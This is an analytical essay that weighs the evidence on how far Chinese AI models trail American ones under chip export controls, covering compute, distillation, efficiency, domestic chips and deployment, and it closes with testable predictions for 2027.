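Public tests probably make Chinese models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives eight, the same as CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro. A general gap of six to eight months in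 mid-2026 fits most of this evidence.

### Why open against closed is a poor measure of China

According to Lambert, all the leading open models in the year to February 2026 were Chinese, but before that they were almost always Meta's Llama models. For much of the period, the earlier three-month gap is therefore between Meta and other American companies, so it is weak evidence of how export controls affected China.

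Some Chinese models are also closed. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service and has shown signs of releasing more of its models that way. If Alibaba and its rivals kept their best models closed, open models would fall further behind the frontier even if China did not. A strong open model from an American company would narrow the gap between open and closed models without any change in China. American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

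The direct comparison of Chinese and American models is the better measure of the effect of export controls, though it lacks a test of one closed Chinese model, and that gap could affect the result.

### Why a steady gap settles little

The gap between China and the US has stayed steady through four years of chip controls, but this does not show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Critics can argue that the controls have failed because China has not fallen further behind. Defenders can answer that the controls have not yet slowed China because its developers kept getting good chips. It is also possible that the controls have worked all along and that China would otherwise have caught up.

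Many Chinese companies have about a tenth of their leading rivals' compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap in model ability has changed little because the compute ratio has changed little.

If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given size of run about 17 months later. A seven-month lag corresponds to only a 2.6-fold shortage of compute, so Chinese companies seem to have made up for the remaining factor of about four by other means. If better methods also triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, a tenfold shortage causes a lag of only ten months, and Chinese companies made up for a factor of two.

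The calculation is crude because it compares a tenfold figure for whole budgets with a growth rate for single runs. But it shows that the two sides disagree about where the factor of two to four came from, and whether it would last if the shortage got worse.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

The final training run is the weakest part of the case that chips matter. DeepSeek's V3 was an early example of a strong model from a small run, and Epoch AI's estimates show that others followed:

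| Model | Released | Training compute, operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 did about as well with 86 times less compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, and K2.5 used 11 times less compute than GPT-5. The compute figures for the American models are speculative. Even so, the best Chinese models improved by 15 points in 13 months while their training runs less than doubled in size.

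Defenders of the controls answer that companies need most of their chips for other work, as Heim and Huang argued in early 2025. The share used for other work has grown since then. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training took 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training would rise from 5 percent to 55 percent. A Chinese company that matched them in pre-training could therefore still be far behind in total compute. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so the shift also makes limits on memory matter more and limits on calculating speed matter less.

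Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, though a follower could in principle avoid that spending by waiting to see what works. Scarce compute may also leave Chinese developers with fewer researchers. Qian says it makes researchers in China less free to try ideas, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Higher pay is another reason to stay. Qian puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of those at American laboratories, though Epoch AI's comparison for junior staff gives about half after adjusting for prices.

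### Copying methods and learning from rivals' models

Followers can save more compute than leaders by copying methods that others have shown to work and by training on a better model's answers.

Copying can be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But a laboratory copying a model still has to find out which details matter and then train its own, which might take another three months. Leaders copy too, especially from companies that publish their methods and parameters.

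Training on another model's output, usually called distillation, favours followers more clearly. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. One of these, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored 93 percent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97, but only 49 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. A smaller model can therefore learn a narrow skill with little compute but misses much of the larger model's wider knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks severalfold, but not tenfold. This is close to the factor of two to four that the lag implies.

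Chinese companies appear to have used distillation heavily. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026)). Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. But The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies, including the FBI, made the same accusation against Chinese developers.

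The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so their answers would contain few good examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 is a counterexample, since CAISI found it closer to the American frontier on cyber than on general ability.

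Distillation can bring a company near the frontier but can't easily take it past, and it depends on access to rivals' models, which those rivals can restrict. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this. If access to American models has been making up for scarce chips, losing it would make the same shortage hurt more, because a company would have to do more reinforcement learning of its own, which takes chips.

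### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

The argument that scarcity made Chinese companies efficient is partly true, because a company with few chips has more reason to risk an untested method. A leading company would lose far more if the method failed, because its training runs are many times larger.

The results show up in cost. On UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a full-length attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but even a twelvefold increase would leave V4-Pro at about $14. Opus 4.5 also got further in the attack than V4-Pro, so their costs are not directly comparable. V4-Pro's advantage was modest in CAISI's fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent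 more expensive.

Epoch AI replies that efficiency gains narrow the gap only if the leading companies don't get them too. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute needed for training, a company with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage. DeepSeek publishes its best methods, so American companies can use them. Some methods help large companies more, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which brings bigger savings as training runs grow. Google and OpenAI also produced most of the field's largest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, which is hard to explain if scarcity is the main source of good ideas.

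The chip shortage has probably pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper models, which gives them an advantage with customers who care about price. The evidence that the shortage helps them reach the frontier is much weaker.

### China's own chip industry

Jensen Huang and Brookings object that cutting China off guarantees its chipmakers a market and gives Beijing a reason to support them, so any shortage will be temporary and the United States will lose its influence over China's AI industry. Supporters of the controls usually reply that Beijing's plans to replace foreign chips predate them, but Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's.

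The disagreement is largely about timing. Huawei was on course to produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run. Some people expect China's electricity supply to make up for its weaker chips, since China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that cheap power helps to run inefficient chips but can't replace the chips and memory China lacks.

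A delay of a few years matters more if AI systems begin to do much of the research on their successors. The companies with the most chips could then run the most AI systems as researchers, and their lead in ability would grow even if the ratio of their compute to their competitors' stayed constant. If AI systems don't take on that research, the United States could easily lose more by helping a competing chip industry grow than it gains from a temporary lead.

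### Running models for many users

A country can train one excellent model and still lack the chips to let most of its companies use it. Heim and Huang estimate that deployment takes most of an AI company's compute. A shortage might therefore affect deployment first.

Deployment also brings in revenue. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Much of the difference comes from better American models and richer customers, but a company without enough chips to serve more users also loses the revenue they would bring.

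Companies can run finished models on weaker chips, as Tencent already does with domestic ones. Running an open model also doesn't require its developer's chips. CAISI downloaded V4-Pro and ran it on American cloud servers with H200s and B200s, as any foreign company could. A chip shortage in China therefore does little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. It does limit their use inside China, their developers' income, and the number of agents that Chinese laboratories can use for their own research.

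### What each side should expect by the end of 2027

The new limit on rented computing should change the ratio of Chinese to American compute, which makes a test possible. If China's total compute stays level or grows by a quarter in 2027, while the world's again grows 2.6-fold, the lag would increase by three to seven months, based on the earlier calculation. Models appear some time after the chips that train them, so perhaps half of that increase would be visible by December. The lag would then have grown from seven months to roughly nine to eleven.

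Tom's Hardware expects a lag of nine months, compared with the three to six months Mozilla estimated for open models in September, but it doesn't explain how it reached that figure. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Together, these reports point to the rule as the cause, because if worldwide demand had caused the shortage, other customers would have used the spare capacity. Zhipu was worth about $65 billion in July, so lack of money is a less convincing explanation than it would have been a year earlier.

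| View | What to expect by the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips determine who stays near the frontier | A lag of nine months or more, widest on private tests | A lag of seven months or less although China's compute grew much more slowly |
| Followers can copy and distil | A lag of about five to eight months | A lag that grows once American companies protect their models' outputs |
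| Scarcity makes developers efficient | Chinese methods that save compute faster than American companies adopt them | American models of similar ability at the same or lower cost |
| Controls build up China's chip industry | Leading Chinese models trained mainly on Chinese chips | Developers still going abroad for Nvidia chips for their largest runs |
| Controls mainly limit deployment | Good Chinese models that are expensive or rationed inside China | Chip rental prices in China falling to the level abroad |

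The lag between Chinese and American models should be measured by comparing them directly and averaging over at least half a year, because it has ranged from four to 14 months and a single release can change it a lot.

Even then, a wider gap might have another cause. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation only weeks before the United States restricted rentals. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would help to separate the effects of these two changes. If start-ups that rent much of their computing, such as MiniMax and Moonshot, fall behind and the large companies don't, the shortage of chips is the likelier cause. If they all fall behind, the likelier cause is lost access to American models' outputs or faster progress by American companies.
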